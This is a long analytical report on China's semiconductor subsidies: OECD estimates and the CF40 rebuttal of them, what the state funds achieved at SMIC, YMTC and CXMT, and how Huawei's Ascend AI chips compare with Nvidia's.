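The 2019 study estimated that its 21 companies received more than $50 billion in total support over 2014–2018. TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that these companies made up two-thirds of the world market. Seventeen of them were not Chinese, so the $50 billion covers large chip companies worldwide. The four Chinese companies were the fab operators SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging firm JCET, and Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by a state university.

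All 21 companies benefited from research support and investment incentives. Below-market finance made up a third of the total, and the OECD found it concentrated in one jurisdiction. The abstract does not name it, but Sauvage and Steidl's discussion of state shareholdings makes clear that it was China. They also found that the four Chinese companies had expanded their assets but earned comparatively low profit margins. Under the OECD's formula, low returns on a growing amount of state capital produce a large equity subsidy.

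TechNode reported that Samsung and Intel received about as much state support as the Chinese companies, but that it was a much smaller part of their business because their revenue was far higher.

MAGIC covers more companies and more years. Its June 2026 release covers 15 industries from 2005 to 2024, and subsidies in those industries reached $108 billion in 2024. It records what companies received rather than what governments disclose, so it includes support from provincial and city governments. The OECD reports that subsidies to chip companies worldwide averaged just over 2% of revenue, but the rate for Chinese companies reached nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. Support has since risen in most regions. Chip companies worldwide received more in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales rose 30%, so subsidies fell slightly as a share of revenue.

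Companies that receive larger subsidies relative to their revenue can still receive less money in total if their sales are small. According to industry figures that Kennedy reproduces, companies based in the United States have 50.4% of the world's chip sales and Chinese companies have 4.5%. At those shares, a subsidy of 1% of the American companies' revenue would be worth slightly more than a subsidy of 10% of the Chinese companies' revenue. This comparison is rough because the sales figures leave out what SMIC and other contract manufacturers earn, but American chip companies probably received more in total. Some of that money may have come from China, since MAGIC assigns subsidies by where a company is based, regardless of which government paid them.

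MAGIC doesn't count cheap equity. The OECD says it is working to add it, and acknowledges that some governments have used share purchases to build up national chip companies. The omission matters more for chips than for steel or aluminium, whose producers borrow heavily and receive much of their support as cheap loans. For China's chip companies, the "nearly 10%" figure excludes the benefit from the Big Fund and the local funds, whose money makes up the $142 billion. The two figures measure almost entirely different things, so neither can confirm the other.

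### The dispute over the OECD's figures

China's government rejected the June 2026 report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhu and Guo replied in more detail in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, using the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies. They work at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank whose members include government officials, financiers and academics.

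Zhu and Guo object mainly to the OECD's benchmark for loans. They say the OECD treats China's loan prime rate, a reference rate for bank lending, as the best rate any borrower could get. It then adds a premium for the borrower's risk and counts the difference between the resulting rate and the actual rate as a subsidy. But in March 2026, 48.8% of Chinese loans had rates below the loan prime rate, 9.3% were at it and 41.9% were above it. Zhu and Guo conclude that the prime rate is closer to an average than a minimum. They add that Chinese mortgage rates have been below the corresponding prime rate since 2023, which they attribute to weak housing demand rather than a subsidy for households.

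The choice of base rate can change the estimated subsidy considerably. For a 10 billion yuan loan at 2.8%, with a risk premium of one percentage point, the subsidy is 120 million yuan a year if the base rate is 3%, but 70 million if it is 2.5%.

Zhu and Guo are probably right that the loan prime rate is not a floor, and a method that treats it as one will overstate the subsidy to safe borrowers. But an average rate does not show what a private bank would charge a new fab with no profits. State banks also make most of China's corporate loans, so the average partly reflects state lending.

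For chips, though, this argument matters much less. Zhu and Guo quote the OECD's estimate that Chinese companies in MAGIC received subsidies worth 2.4% of revenue over 2005–2024, of which cheap loans made up 1.6 percentage points. That is an average across all the industries, including steel and shipbuilding. The OECD finds that the subsidy from cheap loans is not very large in technology industries, where companies raise more of their money by selling shares. Correcting the benchmark would lower the figure for Chinese chip companies, but most of it would probably remain.

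Zhu and Guo also argue that China's newer industries have outgrown their subsidies. SMIC reported 1.1 billion yuan in subsidies in 2018, nearly 5% of its revenue and more than its profit for the year. By 2025, subsidies had fallen to 2.3% of its revenue. Across all the listed companies, reported subsidies peaked at 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 175.8 billion in 2025, with about two-thirds going to older industries.

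These numbers are useful evidence that SMIC has come to rely less on grants, but they are a poor measure of its total support. When the Big Fund buys new SMIC shares, SMIC records the money as capital from an investor, not as a subsidy, however low a return the fund accepts. Big Fund II put $1.5 billion into SMIC. If the fund earned five percentage points a year less than a private investor would have required, the benefit to SMIC from this one investment was $75 million a year, or about 540 million yuan. That is half of all the subsidies SMIC reported in 2018. The five-point gap is only an assumption, but Zhu and Guo in effect assume a gap of zero, because they treat equity as market finance. That is reasonable for a private buyer of shares, but the Big Fund exists to carry out industrial policy.

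Zhu and Guo's sample also leaves out some of the companies where subsidies may matter most. CXMT applied for a stock market listing only in December 2025, so data on listed companies doesn't cover its years of heavy losses. Subsidies can also fall as a share of revenue without shrinking in amount. Zhu and Guo's figures for the carmaker BYD show subsidies holding at 2–3 billion yuan a year while their share of revenue fell from 1.6% to 0.3% because sales grew rapidly.

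The OECD also reports that many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants one by one now publish a single total. This affects both sides, because outsiders can no longer check what the total includes.

### What range is defensible?

A reasonable estimate of the capital that the Chinese state has directed into chips through its funds is about $100 billion by the end of 2023, or about $150 billion with Big Fund III. Both figures are for money raised or pledged, and companies have received less. The $322 billion figure is not a defensible estimate of spending.

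None of the sources gives a total for the whole Chinese industry in the strict sense of subsidy, but their figures allow a rough estimate for 2014–2023. Below-market finance made up a third of the $50 billion in the OECD's 2019 study, or about $17 billion over five years, and most of it apparently went to the four Chinese companies. At that pace, it would come to about $33 billion over ten years. Direct payments at their 2022 level would add about $17 billion, for a total of $50 billion.

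That total is probably too low. It leaves out tax relief, cheap land and electricity, and below-market finance for every Chinese company outside the OECD's four. It also doesn't account for the growth of the state funds after 2018. However, direct payments were probably smaller in the early years than in 2022. Doubling the total to cover the omissions gives $100 billion, so $50 billion to $100 billion over the decade seems defensible as an order of magnitude. A full study that valued the state's shareholdings company by company could still produce a figure outside this range.

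By this measure, a decade of Chinese subsidies cost about as much as the $77 billion package the United States adopted in 2022, but the Chinese money went to a much smaller industry. American chip companies had sales of $264 billion in 2023 and, based on the market shares above, sell about eleven times as much as Chinese ones.

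## What have the subsidies achieved?

In 2026 China had the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, third-largest supplier of flash memory by volume and fourth-largest maker of DRAM. Yet factories in China still made less than a fifth, by value, of the chips the country bought. How analysts judge the policy begun in 2014 depends largely on which of these facts they emphasise and on how much of the progress they think would have happened without state money.

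### Results against the targets

A common way to measure progress toward the 70% self-sufficiency target for 2025 is to divide the value of chips made in China, including those from foreign-owned fabs, by the value of chips bought there. Shen's *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025* reports that the research firm IC Insights put this ratio at 10.2% in 2010 and 15.9% in 2020, and in 2021 forecast 19.4% for 2025. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) expected production of $33.6 billion in 2025 in a market of $183 billion, or about 18.4%. Reaching 70% would have required production of $128 billion.

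Chip production in China grew by about 48% between 2020 and 2025, but China's chip market grew by 28%, so the share of the market supplied by production in China rose only 2.5 percentage points. Chinese companies account for only part of that share, because the production figure includes foreign-owned fabs in China.

*China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) gives a higher figure of around 33% for 2024 but doesn't define it. The figure may include chips designed by Chinese companies but made abroad. Either way, China fell well short of 70%. Manners also reports that 13 industry executives, including the chairmen of the flash-memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura, have a new plan to reach 80% by 2030. By then, they also aim to have built and tested a 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment.

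China did better against the 2014 Guideline's goals. The goal for 2020 was mass production at 16/14 nm, and by 2023 SMIC was making a 7 nm phone processor. MERICS notes that TSMC introduced its own 7 nm process in 2018, which puts SMIC roughly five years behind. The sales goal for 2015 was 350 billion yuan. Sales reached 1,733.1 billion yuan in 2025, according to 中财网's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that doesn't name its source. If the industry exactly met the 2015 goal, it then grew by about 17% a year for a decade. The Guideline's target was more than 20% a year, but only until 2020.

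China's chip output rose from 108.72 billion units in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Unit output is a poor measure of computing power because a cheap power-management chip counts as much as an AI processor.

### SMIC and older-generation chips

SMIC ranks third among foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was more than $3 billion, or 5.4% of the market, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung, in second place, had 5.9%. Two other Chinese foundries, Hua Hong and Nexchip, ranked sixth and ninth, and together with SMIC they had about 8.5% of the market. TSMC had 72.5%, about 13 times SMIC's share.

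SMIC has narrowed the gap with Samsung but fallen further behind TSMC. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that SMIC's market share fell from 6% in early 2025 to 5% in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue kept setting records. Over the same period, TSMC's share rose from 68% to 75%, mostly because of orders for AI chips that SMIC can't make to a comparable standard.

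SMIC's strength is in older-generation chips, usually defined as 28 nm and above, which go into cars, appliances and power supplies. *Wins and Losses* (2024), a CSIS review of research on Chinese industrial policy, finds the same pattern among chip designers.

According to a Bloomberg study cited by CSIS, Chinese chip designers raised their share of the world market from 2% in 2014 to 8% in 2023, largely in analog chips, microcontrollers and image sensors made on older processes.

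These factories are busy and profitable. Counterpoint Research reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, attributes most of the demand to Chinese customers, but adds that these results don't show China closing the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips.

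### YMTC and CXMT

Chinese companies have gained the most market share in memory. YMTC makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. In the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third in the world, supplying 16.5% of NAND by volume, ahead of Japan's Kioxia and America's Micron, according to 권's *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (2026). It stayed third the next quarter with 16%, as 证券时报's *机构：2026年第三季度长江存储NAND闪存比特出货量位居第三 市场份额为16%* reports.

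YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue in the second quarter, because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centres use. Its revenue share still rose from 9% to 14% in the year to early 2026. 권 attributes part of its success to Xtacking, a technique in which YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two together. This lets it add layers of memory cells with the equipment it already has, despite US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* reports that YMTC now mass-produces flash with 267 layers.

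CXMT's rise in DRAM was faster. Its share of world DRAM revenue grew from less than 1% in 2023 to 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later (Park, 2026, *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share*). Its share slipped to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, when Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%.

A worldwide memory shortage accounts for much of this success. Caixin's *YMTC Overtakes Kioxia by Shipments to Rank No. 3* (2026) traces the shortage to heavy investment in North American AI data centres. Samsung and SK Hynix concentrated on high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which created a shortage of ordinary DRAM that CXMT could supply.

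*中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, about 7.1 times the level of a year earlier, and that its gross margin was almost 90%. It also reports that the whole DRAM market grew to 4.7 times its earlier size while the volume shipped rose by only about 4%, which means that most of the market's growth came from higher prices. CXMT's revenue would therefore have more than quadrupled even if its market share had not changed.

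### Chipmaking tools

Chinese equipment made up 35% of the chipmaking tools used in China in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) takes the 35% figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The share passed 40% in etching, which removes material from a wafer, and in thin-film deposition, which adds material. The article also cites reports that the government approves fab expansions only if companies buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has met that requirement, according to Tom's Hardware.

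China remains a very large buyer of foreign chipmaking equipment. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, puts China's spending on chipmaking equipment at $49.3 billion in 2025, out of $135 billion worldwide. If 35% of that money went to Chinese suppliers, about $32 billion went to foreign ones.

### Failed projects and corruption

The most notorious failure is Wuhan Hongxin, a project to build an advanced fab in the same city as YMTC. The site had been abandoned by 2021. CSIS puts the initial investment at $18.97 billion, but that was probably the planned budget rather than money spent.

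Hongxin was part of a rush into the industry. Chinese state media counted more than 58,000 new semiconductor-related companies between January and October 2020. CSIS says many of these investments were low quality and produced little.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a much more established company, defaulted on a bond in November 2020 after years of debt-funded acquisitions. It entered court-supervised bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021, and new investors took it over the following year. Unigroup was one of the policy's largest failures, but it was also the parent of YMTC, one of the main successes. It had founded YMTC with the Big Fund, and YMTC kept operating throughout.

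There was corruption in the Big Fund. Several prominent figures in the chip industry were under arrest by the end of 2022, and CSIS lists Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president, among those found guilty.

Many government guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investment into favoured industries, also failed to raise or spend their money. China had more than 1,800 of these funds by 2021, with a combined target of $1.52 trillion, but only 26% had reached their target size and about a third had made any investment, according to a CSIS summary of research by Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia. The funds cover many industries, but the finding is another reason to distrust chip subsidy totals that add up announced amounts.

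### Kennedy's verdict of "disruptive failure"

Kennedy sorts Chinese industries by whether they have caught up with the world's leaders and whether they have upset the global market. Electric vehicles are a "disruptive success" and commercial aircraft a "conforming failure". Advanced semiconductors are a "disruptive failure" because China remains far behind despite improving in absolute terms, and its efforts have unsettled the industry elsewhere.

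Kennedy attributes the disruption to the race between governments to subsidise and restrict chips, and to Chinese companies cutting prices and adding capacity in older-generation chips and memory, rather than to new technology. The point about Chinese companies looks weaker after 2026, when memory was scarce and foundries were raising prices, but overcapacity could return once demand slows.

Kennedy's main evidence of failure is that Chinese companies had 4.5% of world chip sales in 2024, while American companies had 50.4%. Chinese firms also spend 9.2% of their sales on research and development, compared with 17.7% for American firms. Together, these figures imply that American companies spend more than 20 times as much on research and development.

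The 4.5% figure is unreliable. SIA (2024), the US industry association's factbook, put China's share at 7.2% for 2023. The reported share then fell by more than a third in one year while Chinese production was expanding, which suggests that the association changed what it counts. Using 7.2% lowers the ratio of research spending to about 13. 中财网 puts China's share of the world market at 27.4% in 2025, but it probably adds the revenue of designers, fabs and packaging firms, which would count the same chip several times.

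Kennedy's figure also predates the memory boom. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that the industry's statistics body projects world chip sales of $1.5 trillion for 2026, or an average of $375 billion a quarter. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about $17.6 billion, or 4.7% of that average. CXMT alone may therefore now have as large a share of world sales as Kennedy gives for all of China, though mostly because of high prices. American companies have also gained, with 53.4% of world sales in 2025.

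Kennedy's breakdown of the industry by value added in 2024 is more informative than a single market share:

| Part of the industry | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 28% | 2% |
| Wafer fabrication | 27% | 10% |
| Materials | 20% | 8% |
| Analog, discrete and other chips | 14% | 38% |
| Memory chips | 6% | 22% |
| Logic chips | 6% | 73% |
| Chipmaking equipment | 5% | 41% |
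| Design software and licensed designs | 2% | 66% |

China is strong in manufacturing but weak in logic chips, equipment and design software, which matter most for AI processors. The fabrication figure probably includes foreign-owned fabs in China. On this evidence, Kennedy's verdict is right about advanced logic chips but too harsh on memory and older-generation chips.

Ho judges the subsidies more favourably, based on what local governments built. Setting aside "a few headline-grabbing failures", Ho points to CXMT in Hefei, YMTC in Wuhan and SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Shenzhen. Subsidies for products that use chips, such as electric cars and AI servers, create demand for chipmakers, which learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more. Ho's examples show that this system can produce strong companies, but because they are all successes, they can't show whether a few well-chosen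 projects would have achieved as much for less money.

### How much did the subsidies cause?

An industry that grows after receiving subsidies might have grown without them. The broadest attempt to estimate how much growth is due to subsidies comes from the OECD, which links them to about 22% of the market-share gains of all expanding companies in its MAGIC database, and to 60% of the gains of the Chinese companies. At that average, if a Chinese company's share of the world market rose from 5% to 10%, three of those five percentage points would be attributed to subsidies.

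This average covers all 15 industries in MAGIC, so it may not hold for chips, and it leaves out the Big Fund's cheap equity. Governments may also favour companies that were going to grow anyway, which would make subsidies look more effective than they are. The OECD found no significant gains in productivity or profitability from the subsidies.

Studies of listed Chinese companies have not found that subsidies made them more productive. Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li examined 1,120 firms that reported support under Made in China 2025 between 2015 and 2018. According to CSIS's summary, the firms spent more on research relative to sales, but there was no evidence of more patents, higher productivity or higher profits. A second study, with Mengjia Ren, found that subsidies from 2007 to 2018 were associated with higher employment but lower productivity. Both studies cover many industries, not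 just chips, and the first spans only four years, which is a short time in which to judge a new fab. CXMT, for example, recorded only losses through 2024.

The most detailed estimate of a Chinese subsidy programme's effects is for shipbuilding. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur modelled the world industry and compared actual results with a simulation in which China gave no subsidies. They estimated support at 550 billion yuan over 2006–2013. The subsidies raised China's market share, and three-quarters of the extra production replaced production in Japan and South Korea. But each 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders.

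Barwick and colleagues found that shipbuilding subsidies for new firms wasted the most money, because they drew in inefficient producers. Subsidies for investment or production worked better, since more of the money went to large, efficient shipyards. The 58,000 new chip companies of 2020 suggest a similar problem. But unlike in shipbuilding, money alone can't buy the best chipmaking equipment or know-how.

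Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and co-authors studied chip policies around the world from 2010 to 2022. According to CSIS, they found that China spent the most, though not an unusual amount for its size. They attribute China's slow progress partly to limited access to foreign technology, which had been crucial to chip industries elsewhere. None of the studies CSIS reviews estimates the effect of the Big Fund alone.

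Kennedy gives most of the credit to Washington, calling China's progress "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018". Export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought abroad, and gave fabs a reason to try Chinese tools. For equipment, the timing supports this view, because the domestic share of tools jumped in 2025 and Big Fund III did not announce its first purchase until September of that year. Money from the earlier rounds and the rule on buying Chinese equipment may also have helped.

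The pressure Kennedy describes explains less about the growth of China's memory makers. YMTC and CXMT were both founded in 2016, before that pressure began, and the controls later made it harder for them to buy equipment. CXMT also lost billions of dollars before the memory shortage began. Private investors might have paid for some of its fabs, but probably not for all of them through years of losses. State support therefore probably greatly increased how much DRAM CXMT could sell in 2026, while the price it received depended on the world market.

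The boom has also reduced the net cost of that support, at least on paper. CXMT listed its shares in July 2026, and by August 4 the company was worth 3.68 trillion yuan (Chen, 2026, *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*). Even if new shares have since diluted Big Fund II's 8.73% stake by a fifth, the stake would be worth about 257 billion yuan at that valuation, more than the fund's entire registered capital of 204.1 billion yuan. But the fund could not sell so many shares without lowering the price, and memory booms have usually ended in a slump.

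## How far behind is a Chinese AI chip?

At the end of 2026, Huawei's best AI chip has between a fifth and a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300, depending on the number format, and half its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, widens both gaps. But in September 2026 Huawei announced faster successors with earlier release dates, which at least halved the gap analysts had forecast for 2027.

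The table gives speeds in PFLOPS (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). Figures for chips due in 2027 or later are Huawei's targets.

| Chip | Release | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.3 | TSMC 4N |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 | TSMC 4N |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | TSMC 4NP |
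| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 17.5 | about 35 | 288 | 22 | TSMC N3P |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | none (0.75 at FP16) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 7 nm, TSMC and SMIC |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 | 1.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 144 | 4 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | SMIC N+3 |
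| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | Probably SMIC N+4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | Unknown |

The 950 figures are for the fastest version of each chip in Huawei's white paper, as compiled in Lockwood's reference notes on the Ascend series. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the later chips. Two of the Nvidia entries are partly derived. The B300's FP8 speed is twice the FP16 speed given in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). Rubin's FP4 speed is implied by Epoch AI's forecasts, and its FP8 speed is half of that. TSMC's 4N and 4NP belong to its 5 nm generation, and N+3 is SMIC's best process in mass production.

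### The gap at each precision

At FP4, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The ratio is only about 5 at FP8, because Nvidia designed the B300 to be unusually fast at FP4. Switching from FP8 to FP4 makes the B300 about 2.7 times as fast, but the 950 only twice as fast. McGuire also found a gap of about five in late 2025, using total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules.

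The 950DT reaches about half the speed of the older H100 at FP8 but has about 20% more memory bandwidth. The B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth and twice its memory. A Huawei chip therefore comes closer to Nvidia's on work that depends on moving data, such as writing long answers, than on work that depends on arithmetic.

Part of the gap comes from the amount of silicon in each chip. The B300 has two logic dies close to the maximum size of about 850 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400 each. The difference in area accounts for a factor of roughly 2.1. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from the B300's denser transistors, higher power budget and the design of its arithmetic units.

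Huawei also sells slower versions of the 950. The Atlas 350, a plug-in card that went on sale in March 2026, uses a 950PR with some of its computing cores switched off. It reaches 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, so a B300 is 8.6 times as fast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), Huawei advertises the card as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. The H20 doesn't support FP4, and Huawei's ratio matches the two products' FP16 speeds, 425 TFLOPS for the Atlas 350 and 148 TFLOPS for the H20.

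### Why the 950 is slower than the 910C at FP16

The 950DT reaches 547 TFLOPS at FP16, 27% less than the 910C, which came out two years earlier and reaches 752. The 950PR reaches 486 TFLOPS and has half the 910C's bandwidth. Total processing performance (TPP) also falls, from about 12,000 for the 910C to about 8,750 for the 950DT.

McGuire reads this as a sign that Chinese fabs are struggling, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier chips. Epoch AI's explanation is more specific but consistent with McGuire's. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of them. Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950, so it shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield.

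The yield formula from the first section shows how much this could help. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce about 3.3 times as many working ones. Each 950DT is 27% slower at FP16, but a wafer of its dies would still provide about 2.4 times as much computing power. The defect rate is an assumption, and spare circuits would raise both yields, but a weaker chip can still be a sensible choice for a company short of good silicon.

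The 950 is also better than the 910C at the shorter number formats that AI developers increasingly use. At FP4, which the 910C doesn't support, the 950DT runs 2.7 times as fast as the 910C does at FP16. Huawei also used some of the die area to support the same style of parallel code as Nvidia's chips, which makes the chip easier to program.

### One chip for reading and another for writing

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. Prefill means reading the user's prompt, and decode means writing the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

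Suppose a model has to read 100 GB of weights from memory to produce each token. The B300 can read that much 80 times a second, the 950DT 40 times and the 950PR 16 times, so for a single user they can generate at most 80, 40 and 16 tokens per second, however fast their arithmetic. Serving several users at once raises total output, because one read can contribute to several answers. In prefill, one read serves thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic speed matters more.

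Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave this difference as the reason for the split. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), he said the 950PR's cheaper memory would save customers money on prefill and on recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user.

Huawei probably also split the product because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce. Xu described both types of memory as Huawei's own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory appears to sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. When production of the 950PR began in early 2026, CXMT could supply plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. Splitting the product let Huawei ship one version immediately and save the HBM for the version that needed it.

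The 950PR roughly matches the RTX Pro 6000, one of Nvidia's lesser chips. The RTX Pro 6000 also offers about 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, using graphics memory instead of HBM.

### Price and power

Huawei doesn't publish a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300:

| | B300 | 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 TFLOPS per dollar | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 times |
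| Bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |

The assumed price is plausible. Lockwood lists a Huawei system with 384 of the older 910C chips at $8.2 million, or about $21,400 per chip, including the equipment that connects them.

The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming a component shortage. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, the chip now costs $32,000, and Nvidia's advantage per dollar grows to 5.4 times on compute and 1.6 times on bandwidth. But Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 in China, so many pay whatever Huawei charges.

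Huawei used to compete better on price. Blablová and Rahman put the Ascend 910B at about $16,000 in 2022 and the H100 at $44,000. The H100 was about 2.6 times as fast at FP16, so the two chips offered nearly the same arithmetic per dollar.

The 910C is about three-quarters as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Both chips draw up to 700 watts, but the 910C delivers 1.07 TFLOPS per watt at FP16 and the H100 delivers 1.41. The B300 draws up to 1,200 watts and delivers 2.08 TFLOPS per watt, almost twice as much as the 910C.

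The gap is wider at FP4. The Atlas 350 card draws just under 600 watts at most and delivers about 2.6 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 11.25 for the B300. A data centre using these cards would need about 4.3 times as much electricity for the same FP4 computing power, before counting cooling and networks. Nvidia claims that Rubin improves performance per megawatt by 5.4 times over the previous generation. How much this matters in China depends on the country's electricity supply, which McGuire considers one of its strengths.

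### Performance in use

The best-known measurement of a Huawei chip is still DeepSeek's estimate that a 910C does about 60% of an H100's work, but the speed this implies depends on whether the H100's theoretical or actual speed is used. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's theoretical 989 TFLOPS and get 593, about 80% of the 910C's own peak. They also cite tests by SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached only 700–750 TFLOPS. If DeepSeek was comparing actual speeds, the 910C managed only about 420–450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of its peak.

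If the 950DT fell short of its specifications by as much as DeepSeek estimated the 910C did, it would deliver about 40% of an H100's FP8 performance rather than 52%. This is only a rough guide because Huawei has since changed both the chip and the software.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the new 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which shows that it considers them good enough to run its models. For training, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia, according to The Straits Times.

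### How the gap has changed since 2018

Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. They found that the best Western chip had gone from about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 to three times as fast in 2025. Their year-by-year figures, however, show that all of that improvement came early:

| Year | Western chip (FP16 TFLOPS) | Chinese chip (FP16 TFLOPS) | Ratio |
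|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nvidia V100 (125) | Ascend 910A (256) | 0.5 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 (312) | Ascend 910A (256) | 1.2 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 (989) | Ascend 910B (376) | 2.6 |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200 (2,250) | Ascend 910C (752) | 3.0 |
| 2025 | Nvidia B300 (2,500) | Ascend 910C (752) | 3.3 |

In 2019 Huawei was ahead by published specifications, with a chip made by TSMC. It lost access to TSMC in 2020 and has fallen further and further behind since. The gap does not narrow in 2026, because Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower at FP16 than its Ascend 910C.

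Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth also grew, from 2.5 times (B200 against 910C) to 5.5 times (Rubin against 950DT). From 2017 to 2025, bandwidth had grown by about 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% in others, and Blablová and Rahman thought the two might be level as soon as the next generation.

### Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers

One other Chinese chip, the BR100, briefly took the lead in FP16 speed. The start-up Biren announced it in 2022 with a speed of 1,024 TFLOPS, slightly above the H100's. But Biren depended on TSMC to make it, and export controls stopped production before it reached large volumes. Chinese engineers could evidently design a chip with competitive specifications when they had access to the best fabs.

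Cambricon is the best known of Huawei's domestic rivals. McGuire rates its best chip of 2025, the Siyuan 590, at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. That is about 250 TFLOPS at FP16, or a third of the performance of Huawei's 910C.

华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000 AI cards in China in 2025, compared with 812,000 for Huawei. Cambricon and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, shipped about 116,000 each. The cards counted differ greatly in speed. Hygon and Moore Threads also design AI chips. All of these companies have to develop their own software and persuade customers to switch to it.

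### The new roadmap and the 17-fold gap

McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast a gap of about 17 times in 2027. McGuire expected 17 times by the second half of that year, measured in TPP. Epoch AI expected 17.5 times, which matches the ratio of Rubin's roughly 35 PFLOPS at FP4 to the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Both used the roadmap Xu presented in September 2025, which listed a single Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027.

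On September 17, 2026, David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, replaced that plan. The 960 will now come in two versions, like the 950. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the old schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 960PR's FP4 speed is 8 PFLOPS, twice the original target (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, 2026).

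Using the new specifications, Rubin's advantage in 2027 is:

| Huawei chip | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT (start of 2027) | 17 times | 17.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Ascend 960DT (from Q1) | 8.8 times | 8.8 times | 2.3 times |
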